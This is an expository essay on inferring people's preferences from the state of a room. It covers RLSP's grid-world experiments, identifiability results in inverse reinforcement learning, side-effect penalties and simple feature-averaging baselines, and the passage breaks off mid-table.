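In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) compare kinds of data by which rewards each leaves indistinguishable. They treat a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns what an observer with unlimited data would learn. Two rewards are tied if the function returns the same thing for both. One source is at least as informative as another if every pair of rewards tied under the first is also tied under the second.

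The table lists some of their results. They let a reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. This creates an extra ambiguity, because the rewards for an action's possible outcomes can change as long as their average stays the same.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
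| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | Rewards for unreachable transitions, and shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Any shaping, and movement of reward between an action's outcomes |
| Trajectories from that policy | The same, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| An optimal policy | Any change that leaves the best actions the same |

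Comparisons of fragments are so informative partly because some fragments are single steps, so a person's answers show what each step is worth apart from any later reward. The comparisons are also informative because the person is assumed to make mistakes at exactly the Boltzmann rate, so the frequency of mistakes shows how strong each preference is.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards produce the same object, such as a distribution over trajectories, they also produce the same value for anything computed from that object. The state of Alice's room, s_0, is the last entry in her trajectory. Two rewards that give every trajectory the same probability therefore give the same total probability to the trajectories ending in s_0, so p(s_0 | θ) is equal for both. The observer's posterior odds between them then equal the prior odds, as they would even if the observer had watched Alice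 for ever.

### Pasts that end in the same room

Observing the room in a single state also leaves some rewards indistinguishable. The likelihood p(s_0 | θ) depends only on the total probability of the pasts that end in s_0, so two rewards that differ only in how they divide that total among those pasts give s_0 the same likelihood.

Suppose Alice has two equally long routes to the door, one with two steps on a carpet and one over bare boards, and neither shows footprints. If each step on the carpet is worth 1 to her, she takes the carpet 88% of the time. If she is indifferent, she takes it half the time. Seeing her cross the carpet once favours the hypothesis that she values it by 1.76 to 1. Seeing her only at the door afterwards doesn't help distinguish the two hypotheses, because she was certain to end up there under either reward.

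The final state also doesn't show the order of Alice's actions. Suppose she will wash the dishes and make the bed, one per step, and values clean dishes at 2 per step and a made bed at 1. Washing the dishes first gains her 1 because they stay clean for longer, so she does that 73% of the time. A recording would therefore give some evidence about which chore she values more, but the tidy room looks the same whichever she did first.

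It is just as hard to tell how much Alice dislikes particular actions. A full basket of apples doesn't show whether she carried them home in one heavy load or four light trips, so an observer can't tell from it how much she dislikes carrying. Even a complete recording wouldn't show her preferences about things she can't influence, such as the oxygen in the air. Her preference about the carpet would appear in a complete recording, but an observer who arrives late can't see it.

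### The reward "1 at s_0, 0 elsewhere"

If the reward is unrestricted, an observer who sees only one state can always find a reward that overfits it. Suppose the observer finds Alice halfway across the room with the vase intact, and call this state s_0. One candidate reward gives k for s_0 and 0 for every other state. If k is large, a Boltzmann-rational Alice will head for s_0 and wait there. As long as she can reach s_0 in T steps and stay, p(s_0 | θ) approaches 1 as k grows. Since no probability exceeds 1, this reward fits at least as well as her true one.

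The fit is no evidence of what Alice wants, because the same method would have worked for any state she could reach and stay in. If the vase had been in pieces, the observer would have concluded just as confidently that she wanted it in pieces. The method also interprets every accident as a preference, as does treating the room as a picture of her goal.

Such a reward guides a robot poorly. Once the robot leaves its starting square to do its job, the room is no longer in state s_0, and the reward is 0 whether or not the vase is whole. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce the robot's total reward unless the robot plans to restore the exact original state later. The reward fits the observation perfectly but contains no general rule about vases.

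A prior that treats each state's reward separately limits the size of k but doesn't solve this problem. States where the vase is whole would still have little in common, except that some lie on the way to s_0. A fixed set of features connects them. If the reward is a weighted sum that includes the number of broken vases, the observer can't reward an intact vase in s_0 without rewarding one everywhere else, including wherever the robot's job takes it. Whoever chose the features has in effect decided which states resemble each other. Using a separate feature for every state would bring the original problem back, and if a neural network learns the features, it is unclear which states will count as similar.

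Other priors favour simple explanations. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person who walks from A to B, who may do so because they like B or because they dislike A. They study rewards that can change over time, where the ambiguity is especially large, and propose choosing the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the behaviour, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain it, and they prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. They also consider rewards built from as few features as possible. Both rules choose among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well, so the chosen reward is only as credible as the assumption that people's rewards are simple in that way.

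### Many rooms instead of one

An observer who sees the rooms of many people with the same reward can learn how often each state occurs. After one trip past an intact vase, the most likely strength of Alice's preference for the safe route was infinite. But if 5 of 100 rooms contain a broken vase, the best estimate is ln(95/5), or about 2.9.

What else the observer learns depends on when the snapshots were taken. From a thousand rooms seen after their owners have reached the door, the observer learns no more about the unmarked carpet than from one. If the snapshots were taken at random moments instead, many would catch people mid-crossing and show which route they prefer. Even then, the observer has to assume that the people are alike. If half of them break the vase 5% of the time and half 50% of the time, the rooms after one trip look the same as if everyone broke it 27.5% of the time.

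In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) infer a reward from the state distribution averaged over the whole trajectory. The observer supplies either the distribution or a sample of states from it. The algorithm trains a simulated agent on the current reward estimate and compares how often the agent and the expert visit each state. It then raises the reward along trajectories that pass through states the agent visits too rarely, and repeats. It calculates the size of each change from an exact gradient of an *f-divergence*, a measure of the difference between two distributions.

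One of their experiments shows why the dynamics still matter even with unlimited observed states. They looked for a reward that would make an agent starting in one corner of a square room spend equal time in every part of it. The inferred reward rises with distance from that corner, because the agent needs more incentive to visit distant places as often as near ones. Rewarding states in proportion to how often they occurred would have given the whole room the same reward.

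Ni and colleagues inferred rewards for simulated walking and running robots from a single expert trajectory, then used those rewards to train new agents from scratch. The agents earned 82% to 102% of the expert's return, depending on the robot. These results don't measure what unordered states reveal, because for these tasks the algorithm also used whole expert trajectories to compute its gradient. In a separate test, the researchers inferred a reward from a four-legged robot's running and used it to train a version with two disabled legs. That version earned a return of 141, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward.

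Ni and colleagues claim that f-IRL recovers a reward on states up to a constant. Their proof assumes that the inferred reward already produces the expert's policy, but matching the states an expert visits does not obviously guarantee matching the expert's choices. For a Boltzmann-rational expert whose reward depends only on states, a short argument shows that it does. Such an expert maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. Suppose two state rewards led to different policies with the same state distribution. Both policies would collect equal amounts of either reward, so each would have to be at least as random as the other to be best for its own reward. They would then be equally random, and both would be best for each reward. But each reward has only one best policy, so the two policies must be the same.

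The remaining conditions are demanding. The theorem Ni and colleagues rely on comes from an earlier method, adversarial IRL. Kang shows that its guarantee holds only when the reward is a function of state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are linked and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the reward can be ambiguous again. Ni and colleagues call the link condition mild, but Kang points out that deterministic environments with few branches often fail it.

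A state distribution also can't reveal a preference about actions if that preference leaves the distribution unchanged. People who like to run clockwise round a circular track spend equal time at every point, and so do people who prefer anticlockwise. An observer who sees only positions will infer that they have no preference. If the state includes velocity, the observer can see which direction they run.

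### When ambiguity is harmless

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a robot that only has to behave well doesn't need the true reward, but an observer who wants to understand people's preferences does. Skalse and colleagues call the data sufficient for a purpose if all the rewards that fit the data equally well give the same answer for that purpose.

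By this standard, potential shaping is harmless when a robot acts under the dynamics and discount factor that Alice faced. This holds even if the robot has an extra task, because the potentials cancel regardless of the other rewards. But shaping can do harm when the dynamics change. Suppose the door to the study now sticks and opens on only 40% of attempts, and a robot that plans perfectly starts in the hall. Under the true reward, trying until the door opens is worth 0.57 and staying put is worth 0, so the robot should keep trying. The shaped reward from the table gives each attempt a penalty of 1, which makes trying worth −0.29, so the robot stays in the hall for good. The penalty exactly offsets the later benefit only if the door always opens.

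Skalse and colleagues prove a more general version of this failure. If rewards can depend on the next state, and the data leave open how reward is distributed across an action's outcomes, the inferred reward can take essentially any values wherever the dynamics have changed. This problem does not arise for a reward that depends only on states and is determined up to a constant, because the constant is harmless under any dynamics.

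Unlike uncertainty about shaping, uncertainty about the strength of a preference can become harmful when the task changes, even if the dynamics stay the same. On Alice's original crossing, going round is better for every vase weight w above ⅓, so a robot with the same job doesn't need to know whether w is ½ or 50. If the robot also earns 10 for arriving early by the direct route, going through the vase is better when w is ½, but going round is still better when w is 50. This matters for inference from a single room, because the robot usually has a different job from the person who lived there.

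Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much harm an ambiguity can do. They object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and then act as if it were the true one. They propose finding the largest loss each choice could cause under any reward that fits, and making the choice for which that loss is smallest. If the robot knows only that w lies between 0 and 1, going through the vase could lose up to 4 compared with the better route (when w is 1), while going round could lose at most 2 (when w is 0). A robot that has to commit to one route should therefore go round.

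To apply this method to a single state, the observer must also decide how unlikely a reward must be before ignoring it, because under Boltzmann rationality almost any reward could have produced the room with some small probability. Ignoring too many rewards may hide a serious risk, but keeping too many makes every choice look dangerous. When even the best choice has an unacceptable worst case, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more evidence if possible and otherwise accepting a weaker guarantee.

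## Weighing every possible past in five small worlds

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five grid worlds, small rooms in which a person or a robot moves one square at a time. They designed each world to isolate one kind of preference, such as wanting a vase kept intact or wanting more apples.

### Two passes through time

RLSP can average the gradient over every possible past without listing each one. Two pasts that reach the same state at the same time have the same chances of every later outcome, so RLSP merges them and keeps only their total probability and total weighted gradient.

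The first pass runs backwards from time 0. It computes Alice's policy under the current θ and the feature totals she can expect from each state:

F_0(s) = φ(s),

F_t(s) = φ(s) + Σ π_t(a | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, a) · F_{t+1}(s′), summed over a and s′.

A single action then contributes g_t(s, a) = φ(s) + E F_{t+1}(s′) − F_t(s) to the gradient.

The second pass runs forwards from time −T. For each state it computes p_t(s), the probability that Alice is there at time t, and G_t(s), the sum of the gradients of all the pasts that lead there, each weighted by its probability. G is 0 at the start, and

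G_{t+1}(s′) = Σ π_t(a | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, a) · [G_t(s) + p_t(s) · g_t(s, a)], summed over s and a.

In the bracket, G_t(s) is the total before the latest action, and the other term is what that action adds. At time 0, RLSP divides G_0(s_0) by p_0(s_0) to get the gradient it uses.

One simple world has a single feature, which is 1 while the vase is broken and 0 while it is whole. Alice walks past the vase twice, each time stepping either around it or into it. The first guess is θ = 0, which means she does each half the time. The two passes give these numbers.

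| Time | Vase | F (broken-vase steps to expect) | p | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Whole | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | Whole | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| −1 | Broken | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0 | Whole | 0 | 0.25 | −0.3125 |
| 0 | Broken | 1 | 0.75 | 0.3125 |

If the observer finds the vase whole, the gradient is −0.3125/0.25 = −1.25, and RLSP lowers the weight on broken vases. If the vase is broken, the gradient is about 0.42, and RLSP raises the weight by a third as much. A whole vase changes the weight more because an indifferent Alice would be less likely to leave it whole. Two walks have only four possible histories, so listing them would have worked just as well. Twenty walks have about a million histories but would add only 36 rows to the table.

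RLSP can't run without the dynamics P, because both passes use them. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer who didn't know the dynamics could hardly tell whether a person had produced some feature of the room. A single state doesn't reveal the dynamics. Shah and Krasheninnikov expect that a robot in an unfamiliar place would have to learn them while acting, and that its simulations of the past would improve as it learned.

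RLSP also needs a person to specify the features, because with a separate weight for every state it could reward only s_0. Finally, it needs a world with few states. A room with 30 squares and 20 breakable objects has about 31 million states, and each additional object doubles that number.

### An instruction with something left out

An inferred reward is awkward to test on its own because it usually rates s_0 about as highly as any other state, so a robot that starts there has little reason to move. The robot won't break the vase, but this is little evidence that the inferred reward is right, since a robot that did nothing would also leave the vase intact.

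Shah and colleagues therefore gave each world two more rewards. The *true reward* includes everything that matters in that world. The *stated reward*, which serves as the robot's instruction, usually leaves something out. In the room with the vase, the stated reward is 1 at a purple door, and the true reward also subtracts 1 for a broken vase. The robot plans for the sum

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_stated,

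where θ_Alice is the inferred reward and λ sets how much the instruction counts. Its score is the true reward it can expect to collect, as a fraction of the most that any policy could expect.

The choice of λ matters because the two rewards often conflict. Suppose the robot starts where Alice stopped, and the inferred reward gives 1 for each step spent there and −1 for each step with a broken vase. The robot has six steps and the two routes from the earlier example, so it can spend five steps at the purple door by going through the vase or three by going round. Staying put is worth 6, going round is worth 3λ and going through the vase is worth 5λ − 6. The robot stays put if λ is below 2 and breaks the vase if λ is above 3. It goes round, as Alice would want, only if λ is between 2 and 3.

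Shah and colleagues tuned λ for RLSP and for the methods they compared it with. Lindner and Shah, who reran the tests in 2021, say there is no clear way to set λ because it depends on the scales of the stated and inferred rewards. They put the adjustable weight on the inferred reward instead, and raised it from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. This made sense because they knew that the stated reward led to bad behaviour, but a robot in somebody's house would not have that information. Successful tests show that the inferred reward helps when λ is well chosen, but it remains unclear how a robot would choose it.

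RLSP had three rivals. One robot simply followed the stated reward. Another also paid a penalty for deviation, proportional to the distance between the current features and those of s_0. The third used *relative reachability*, a penalty for closing off options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

penalty = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

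Here s is the current state and s′ is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. In the version that Shah and colleagues tested, and in a world without chance, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can ever get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because the robot can then never reach any state in which the vase is whole. Pushing a chair brings no penalty if the robot can push it back.

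Krakovna and colleagues want a penalty large enough to stop a robot from walking through a vase to save a few steps, but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette. Their penalty, relative reachability, requires knowing the dynamics but not a list of features, and it doesn't account for how the room reached its current state.

The table gives the results when the observer knows where Alice started.

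| World | Missing from the stated reward | Stated reward alone | Penalty for deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct route | Keeping the vase whole | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Keeping the train and vase whole | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | The whole task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | Nothing | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
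| Batteries, hard version | Keeping the train running | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Keeping the vase whole | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Shah and colleagues built these worlds to show their algorithm's properties, so the number of successes in the last column doesn't indicate how often RLSP would work in a real home.

### The vase, the train and the apples

In the first world, Alice has crossed a room to a door at the top, and the vase on the direct route is whole. RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases. It also mistakenly infers a small positive weight on carpets, because most routes to that door cross one. The mistake does no harm here, and the robot goes round the vase. Both penalties also protect the vase, so a robot can behave well in this world without inferring anything about Alice.

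The second world adds a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if anyone steps on it. One feature indicates a broken train, and each possible train position has its own feature. RLSP infers negative weights on broken trains and broken vases but no weight on the train's position. An unbroken train would have been at that point on the track whatever Alice wanted, so rewarding the position does not make s_0 more probable.

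The robot with the deviation penalty goes straight to the train and breaks it to keep it in place. This reduces the penalty, because a train that has moved on differs from s_0 in two position features, while a broken train in its original place differs only in the feature for being broken. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same fault in any penalty that compares the world with its starting state. In their example, a robot takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it. Relative reachability avoids the fault in the train world because the train would also have moved if the robot had done nothing.

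The apple world has three trees and a basket. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples in s_0. The stated reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has to infer the task. RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples on trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. Only the first is in the true reward, but every apple in the basket was once on a tree and then in Alice's hands, so the same evidence supports all three. The robot picks apples and puts them in the basket.

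Doing nothing is usually optimal under an inferred reward, but in this world the robot can improve on s_0 by adding more apples. The two penalties could not succeed here because the stated reward is zero, and a robot whose only other incentive is to avoid penalties can do no better than stand still, whatever the size of the penalty. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether picking the apples is desirable, since a robot that infers tasks may carry them out instead of the one Alice has set.

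### One battery fewer

The fourth world has a toy train that can't break but stops after running for ten steps without a new battery. Used batteries are not replenished. There were two spare batteries when Alice started. In s_0 there is one, and the train is running. The true reward favours a running train and being at the purple door. The robot's instruction includes both in the easy version and only the door in the hard version.

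Alice wants a battery put in, but this is irreversible, so both penalties count it as damage. In the easy version, the robot still does it if the penalty is small compared with the reward for a running train. In the hard version, no penalty weight gives the robot a reason to use the battery, because it gets no reward for doing so. Relative reachability also doesn't penalise the robot for letting the train stop, since the train would have stopped if the robot had done nothing.

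RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries. With these weights, the robot succeeds in both versions. It picks up the remaining battery and waits at the purple door, leaving only to deliver the battery to the train.

Alice doesn't actually dislike batteries, but the evidence that she does is almost the same as the evidence that she wants a running train. Suppose the train is about to stop with ten steps to go, and Alice's weights are −b for each spare battery and c for a running train. Putting a battery in leaves one fewer spare for ten steps and keeps the train running for those steps. The action is worth 10b + 10c to her, so her choice depends only on b + c. She puts the battery in 88% of the time whether the weights are b = 0.2 and c = 0 or b = 0 and c = 0.2.

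The remaining battery is some evidence that Alice wanted the train to run. If she could have put batteries in whenever she liked, a strong dislike of batteries would have led her to get rid of both early. Still, Shah and colleagues call the two preferences "nearly indistinguishable", and RLSP gives some weight to each.

In this room the division is harmless, because either preference leads the robot to put the battery in the train. In a room with spare batteries and no train, a robot with the same weights would have a reason to throw the batteries away. The test scores only the robot's behaviour in the world where it inferred the reward, so it can't detect this kind of error.

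### The vase Alice never went near

In the last world, the vase is far from Alice's route but on the robot's way to the purple door. RLSP infers a weight near zero for broken vases, and the robot walks through the vase.

RLSP's inference from the evidence is correct here, since Alice would almost certainly have left this vase whole whether or not she cared about it. Lindner and Shah say that an algorithm *should* learn nothing significant about vases in this world. The problem is that the robot then treats a weight it has no evidence about as if it were known to be zero.

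Keeping track of its uncertainty would not by itself stop the robot from breaking the vase. The reward is a weighted sum, so a robot that maximises its expected reward uses only the average value of each weight. Shah and colleagues' prior is a bell curve centred on zero, so without evidence each average stays at zero. The robot then acts as if it were sure that Alice was indifferent, and breaks the vase. To behave differently, it has to avoid outcomes whose value is very uncertain, or start with a prior that gives breaking things a negative average weight. In the earlier example with two routes, an average of −½ would be enough, since going through the vase would be worth 5 − 3 = 2 and going round would be worth 3.

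Both penalties save the vase because they don't depend on what Alice wants. They would also have saved a vase she meant to throw away.

### When nobody knows where Alice started

A robot will rarely know what a room looked like when its owner began acting there. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior over starting states, which makes every possible state equally likely at time −T.

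With a uniform prior over starting points, the robot still succeeded in the first four worlds, and some of the weights improved. When the starting point is known, only a few routes lead to the top door in the time available, and most of them cross a carpet. The uniform prior adds many routes that avoid carpets, so the spurious positive weight on carpets nearly disappeared. The weight on broken vases became weaker, because from many starting points Alice would have had no chance to break one. The weight on broken trains became slightly stronger, perhaps because some of the new starting points are close to the track.

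In the apple world, the basket might already have held one or two apples, so Alice may have picked fewer than it seems, and RLSP infers that she likes them less. In the battery world, the charge left in the train shows that it received its battery two steps before s_0. If the train was nearly flat when Alice started, she must have let it stop even though she had a battery available. RLSP gives histories like this some weight and infers that Alice very slightly likes a train that is losing charge, but the robot still delivers the battery.

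In the last world, the robot now spares the vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and the shortest way from there to her own black door goes through the vase, so an intact vase is evidence that she avoided breaking it. Shah and colleagues find it counterintuitive that a robot does better when it has less information. They attribute the improvement to the greater variety of possible pasts, which stops RLSP from overfitting to the few that fit a known starting state. They conclude that the prior over starting states doesn't need to be chosen carefully.

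The far-away vase gives little support to that conclusion. If there is a 10% chance that Alice's one walk passed the vase, and she breaks it half the time if she is indifferent and 5% of the time if she cares, then finding it whole favours caring by only 1.05 to 1. This weak evidence can still change the robot's route, because λ can be small enough for a slight penalty on broken vases to outweigh the instruction's reward for taking the shorter way. Alice actually starts in the bottom left corner in this world, so the robot avoids breaking the vase because of walks she never took.

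### Too short or too long a history

RLSP also has to assume a value for T, the horizon. Shah and colleagues varied this value while keeping Alice's actual horizon fixed, and measured how much true reward the robot collected.

This test used the uniform prior because a wrong T often contradicts a known starting state. Alice can't have filled a basket in fewer steps than it takes to walk to the trees and back, and a train that moves one square per step will be in the wrong place after the wrong number of steps. In such cases p(s_0 | θ) is zero for every θ, so there is no gradient to follow.

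When the assumed T was too small, the robot did worse. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, they could have served many different goals, so RLSP's estimate of her reward remains uncertain.

When T was too large, RLSP still learned what the robot should leave alone, but it underestimated Alice's interest in apples. It also did worse with the batteries. The battery went in two steps before s_0, so if Alice had a hundred steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put it in. Hardly any reward explains why she would wait that long and then act promptly.

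Shah and colleagues found that as T became less accurate, the robot's performance fell gradually to the level it would have reached with the stated reward alone. They conclude that in these worlds a wrong T makes RLSP less useful but not harmful. They are less confident about real life, where people make long, multi-stage plans. If the assumed horizon is too short, it covers only part of such a plan, and they think RLSP might then infer a bad reward.

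The choice of end point causes a related problem. RLSP assumes Alice stops collecting reward at time 0, so it treats whatever she was in the middle of as something she wanted for its own sake. For example, if she is repainting the sitting room when the robot arrives and has heaped the furniture under a sheet, RLSP has to find a reward that favours the heap.

### Combining the two rewards

Adding the inferred reward to the instruction is a crude way to combine them. Shah and colleagues also tried using the instruction as the prior, a bell curve over θ centred on θ_stated. RLSP then adjusts the weights based on s_0, and the robot uses the result directly as its final reward.

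Shah and colleagues explain why this seemingly proper Bayesian reasoning starts from a false assumption. A prior centred on the instruction implies that Alice's past behaviour probably served the instructed goal. But she has been arranging the room to suit herself, and she instructs the robot because she now wants something in it to change. The reward behind her past behaviour should therefore differ from the instruction in a predictable way. If the prior allowed for this, though, the final reward would no longer lead the robot to carry out the instruction.

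They compared the two methods in the vase, train and battery worlds by varying the width of the prior. A wider prior lets the evidence from s_0 produce larger weights, which has much the same effect as a smaller λ. They left out the apples world because the two methods are identical when the stated reward is zero. The methods performed about equally well, with some sign that addition was less sensitive to the width. Addition also works when the two rewards use different features.

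Shah and colleagues would prefer to divide the inferred reward into Alice's *task*, such as going to the black door, and her *frame conditions*, such as not breaking vases. The robot would then follow its own instruction together with her frame conditions. In the earlier example with two routes, the inferred reward for standing where Alice stopped belongs to her task. Without that reward, the robot has no reason to stay there, and it goes round the vase for any λ between 0 and 3.

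A single state doesn't show which weights belong to the task. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest looking at several people who have different tasks but share the same frame conditions, or at one person whose tasks change over time. Shah and colleagues also suggest that, instead of combining the rewards, the robot could tell Alice where they conflict and ask her what she wants.

### Rooms that don't reflect what people want

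RLSP can go wrong even with the right T and starting state, because a room may not be as its owner would like it. Lindner and Shah give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess does not show how clean he would like the room to be.

How strongly the mess suggests that Bob doesn't care about tidiness depends on whether the observer's model includes what he was busy with. Suppose he had a free hour, and tidying was worth 1 to him if he cares about tidiness and 0 if he doesn't. If the model contains only the room, his alternative was to do nothing, worth 0. He would then have left the mess 27% of the time if he cares and 50% of the time if he doesn't, so the mess favours indifference by 1.9 to 1. If his alternative was instead a job worth 3 to him, he would have left the mess 88% of the time if he cares and 95% if he doesn't, so the mess favours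 indifference by only 1.08 to 1. An observer who knows nothing of the owner's life outside the room will therefore tend to conclude that a busy owner doesn't care about tidiness.

Lindner and Shah accept that information from the state can't replace other ways of telling a robot what to do, but hope that it can greatly reduce how much people have to specify.

Oxygen is a harder case, because people would not have put it in the air however much free time they had. RLSP would miss that people want oxygen, and might even infer that they dislike it. A fire that keeps Alice warm in a closed room uses up oxygen, much as the toy train uses up batteries, so the evidence that she wants to be warm would be nearly the same as the evidence that she dislikes oxygen. Shah and colleagues reply that missing such preferences matters little for household robots but could become important for more capable AI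 systems.

Most rooms are also shaped by several people. RLSP assumes one person with one set of weights, so it would have to explain a spotless kitchen and a desk covered in papers as one occupant's wishes, even if one flatmate cleans and the other never does. Flatmates also limit what each other can do. Bob may keep his papers off the kitchen table only because his flatmate Alice complains, but an observer would infer that he likes a clear table. Lindner and Shah expect this situation to need new algorithms.

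### What changed after 2019

Two later papers changed the method. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues replaced the sum over pasts with a direct choice among possible final states. In 2021, Lindner and Shah replaced the complete list of states with sampled pasts. With the same hand-written features, their version produced the same behaviour as RLSP in all five worlds, including the broken vase in the last one. It is much less sensitive to the choice of T, but it discards most of what the observer may know about the starting state.

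Research on household robots has since used language models, instead of simulated pasts, to infer people's preferences from the state of a room. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, hired people online to arrange household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges and other storage places. They kept 432 arrangements by 72 people. They then removed some objects from an arrangement and tested whether a program could put them back where its creator had placed them. The program could see the remaining objects and other arrangements by the same person.

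Programs that used both sources did better than those that used only one. According to Ramachandruni and Chernova, methods that rely on the current scene alone do badly when it contains few objects. People were also less consistent than the artificial users in earlier datasets, who followed fixed rules. One person put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times, so seeing the pantry once would have suggested a more precise preference than the person had.

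In these tests, the language model's general knowledge of which things belong together partly replaces the dynamics used in RLSP. The tests also avoid the problem of Bob's room, because everybody in the dataset was arranging objects on purpose. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) criticises the earlier work for assuming that everything already in the scene is where the user wants it, and for requiring the robot to find a place for every object. Its method lets the robot leave an object alone.

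## Averaging features instead of reasoning about the past

RLSP needs the dynamics, a horizon, a belief about where Alice started and a model of her mistakes. Lindner and Shah compared their version of RLSP with two much simpler rules that use none of these. The simpler rules treat the observed state as something to imitate. They make good baselines because any success can't come from reasoning about the past.

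### Two rules that need only features

*AverageFeatures* uses the features of the observed state as the reward weights:

θ = φ(s_0) / ||φ(s_0)||, which gives r(s) = φ(s_0)·φ(s) / ||φ(s_0)||.

Here ||φ(s_0)|| is the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so θ always has length 1. If the observer has several states, θ is their average feature vector. The robot earns more reward for increasing the features that had high values in the observed states.

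*Waypoints* keeps the observed states separate and rewards the robot for its match with the best-matching one:

r(s) = the largest value of φ(s_i)·φ(s) / ||φ(s_i)|| over the observed states s_i.

AverageFeatures and Waypoints are identical when there is one observed state, but they can differ when there are several. Suppose one observed room has clean dishes and an unmade bed, and another has a made bed and dirty dishes, so their features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). AverageFeatures sets θ = (½, ½). A room with one chore done is then worth ½ and a room with both done is worth 1, so the robot does both. Under Waypoints, a room with one chore done is already worth 1 because it matches an observed room, and doing the other chore adds nothing.

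Both rules need a list of features, at least one observed state and some way to train the robot on the resulting reward. They ignore what Alice could have done, how long she had and what the room was like before. This makes them easier to use, since there is no horizon to get wrong and no need to recompute Alice's policy after every change to θ. But they also ignore how much evidence the room contains. Because θ always has length 1, a room nobody has ever entered produces as strong a reward as one Alice has lived in for years.

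### Matching an expert's features is a different method

AverageFeatures is easy to confuse with Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, which also begins by averaging features. But their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature totals equal the expert's, rather than using the average as a reward.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its expected feature totals, μ(0). In the simpler of its two versions, the first reward weights are μ_E − μ(0), where μ_E is the expert's feature totals. A reinforcement learning algorithm then finds the best policy for those weights, and that policy's totals are computed. The next weights are the remaining gap between μ_E and the totals of a mixture of the policies found so far. The process repeats until the gap is small. The weights are therefore always the difference between the expert's totals and those of another policy or mixture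 of policies.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The table shows six of the fifteen features for the "nice" style, in which the driver avoids collisions above all and prefers the right lane.

| Feature | Share of the driver's time | Weight found by feature matching |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0% | −0.0767 |
| Off the road on the left | 0% | −0.0439 |
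| Left lane | 13% | 0.0077 |
| Middle lane | 20% | 0.0078 |
| Right lane | 60% | 0.0318 |
| Off the road on the right | 7% | −0.0035 |

AverageFeatures would use the middle column, rescaled, as its weights. It would give collisions zero weight, because the driver had none, and it would reward driving off the road on the right, which the driver did only occasionally and presumably to avoid other cars.

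In one of the reckless styles, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane. In another, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, hitting any in the way. Both drivers were in a collision 6% of the time. Feature matching gave collisions the largest of the six reported weights for the driver who hit cars on purpose. For the driver who hit them incidentally, the weight on collisions was about 1/86 of the weight on the middle lane. AverageFeatures would reward collisions in both cases, at about 1/12 and 1/17 of the largest lane weight. Abbeel and Ng note that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their guarantee doesn't cover the weights.

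### The missing subtraction

Lindner and Shah use AverageFeatures as a baseline, not as an estimate from a probability model. The following derivation, which is not theirs, shows which part of such an estimate AverageFeatures keeps.

Imagine an Alice who wants nothing in particular and acts at random. Let p_0(s) be the probability that she leaves the room in state s. Now give her some preferences, and suppose that they multiply the probability of each final state by the exponential of its reward:

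p(s | θ) = p_0(s) · exp(θ·φ(s)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ p_0(s) · exp(θ·φ(s)), summed over all states.

This is a one-step model, because it treats her whole history as a single choice of where to end up. Unlike the direct choice of a final state in Jeon and colleagues' model, it keeps states improbable if she would rarely have reached them by chance. The log-likelihood of the observed state is

ln p(s_0 | θ) = ln p_0(s_0) + θ·φ(s_0) − ln Z(θ).

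The first term doesn't depend on θ, and the gradient of the second is φ(s_0). The gradient of ln Z(θ) is Σ p(s | θ) · φ(s), the average features that the model predicts. At θ = 0 the model predicts undirected behaviour, so

∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) = φ(s_0) − Σ p_0(s) · φ(s) at θ = 0.

The first step from θ = 0 should therefore be in the direction of the observed features minus the average features of undirected behaviour. AverageFeatures uses φ(s_0) without subtracting that average, so it treats even features that would have been in the room anyway as evidence of what Alice wants.

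Alice's two routes to the door illustrate the error. An undirected Alice takes each route half the time, so the average final features are ½ for broken vases, 0 for carpets and 1 for the door. The observer finds the vase intact and Alice at the door.

| | Broken vases | On the carpet | At the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed features, φ(s_0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of undirected behaviour | ½ | 0 | 1 |
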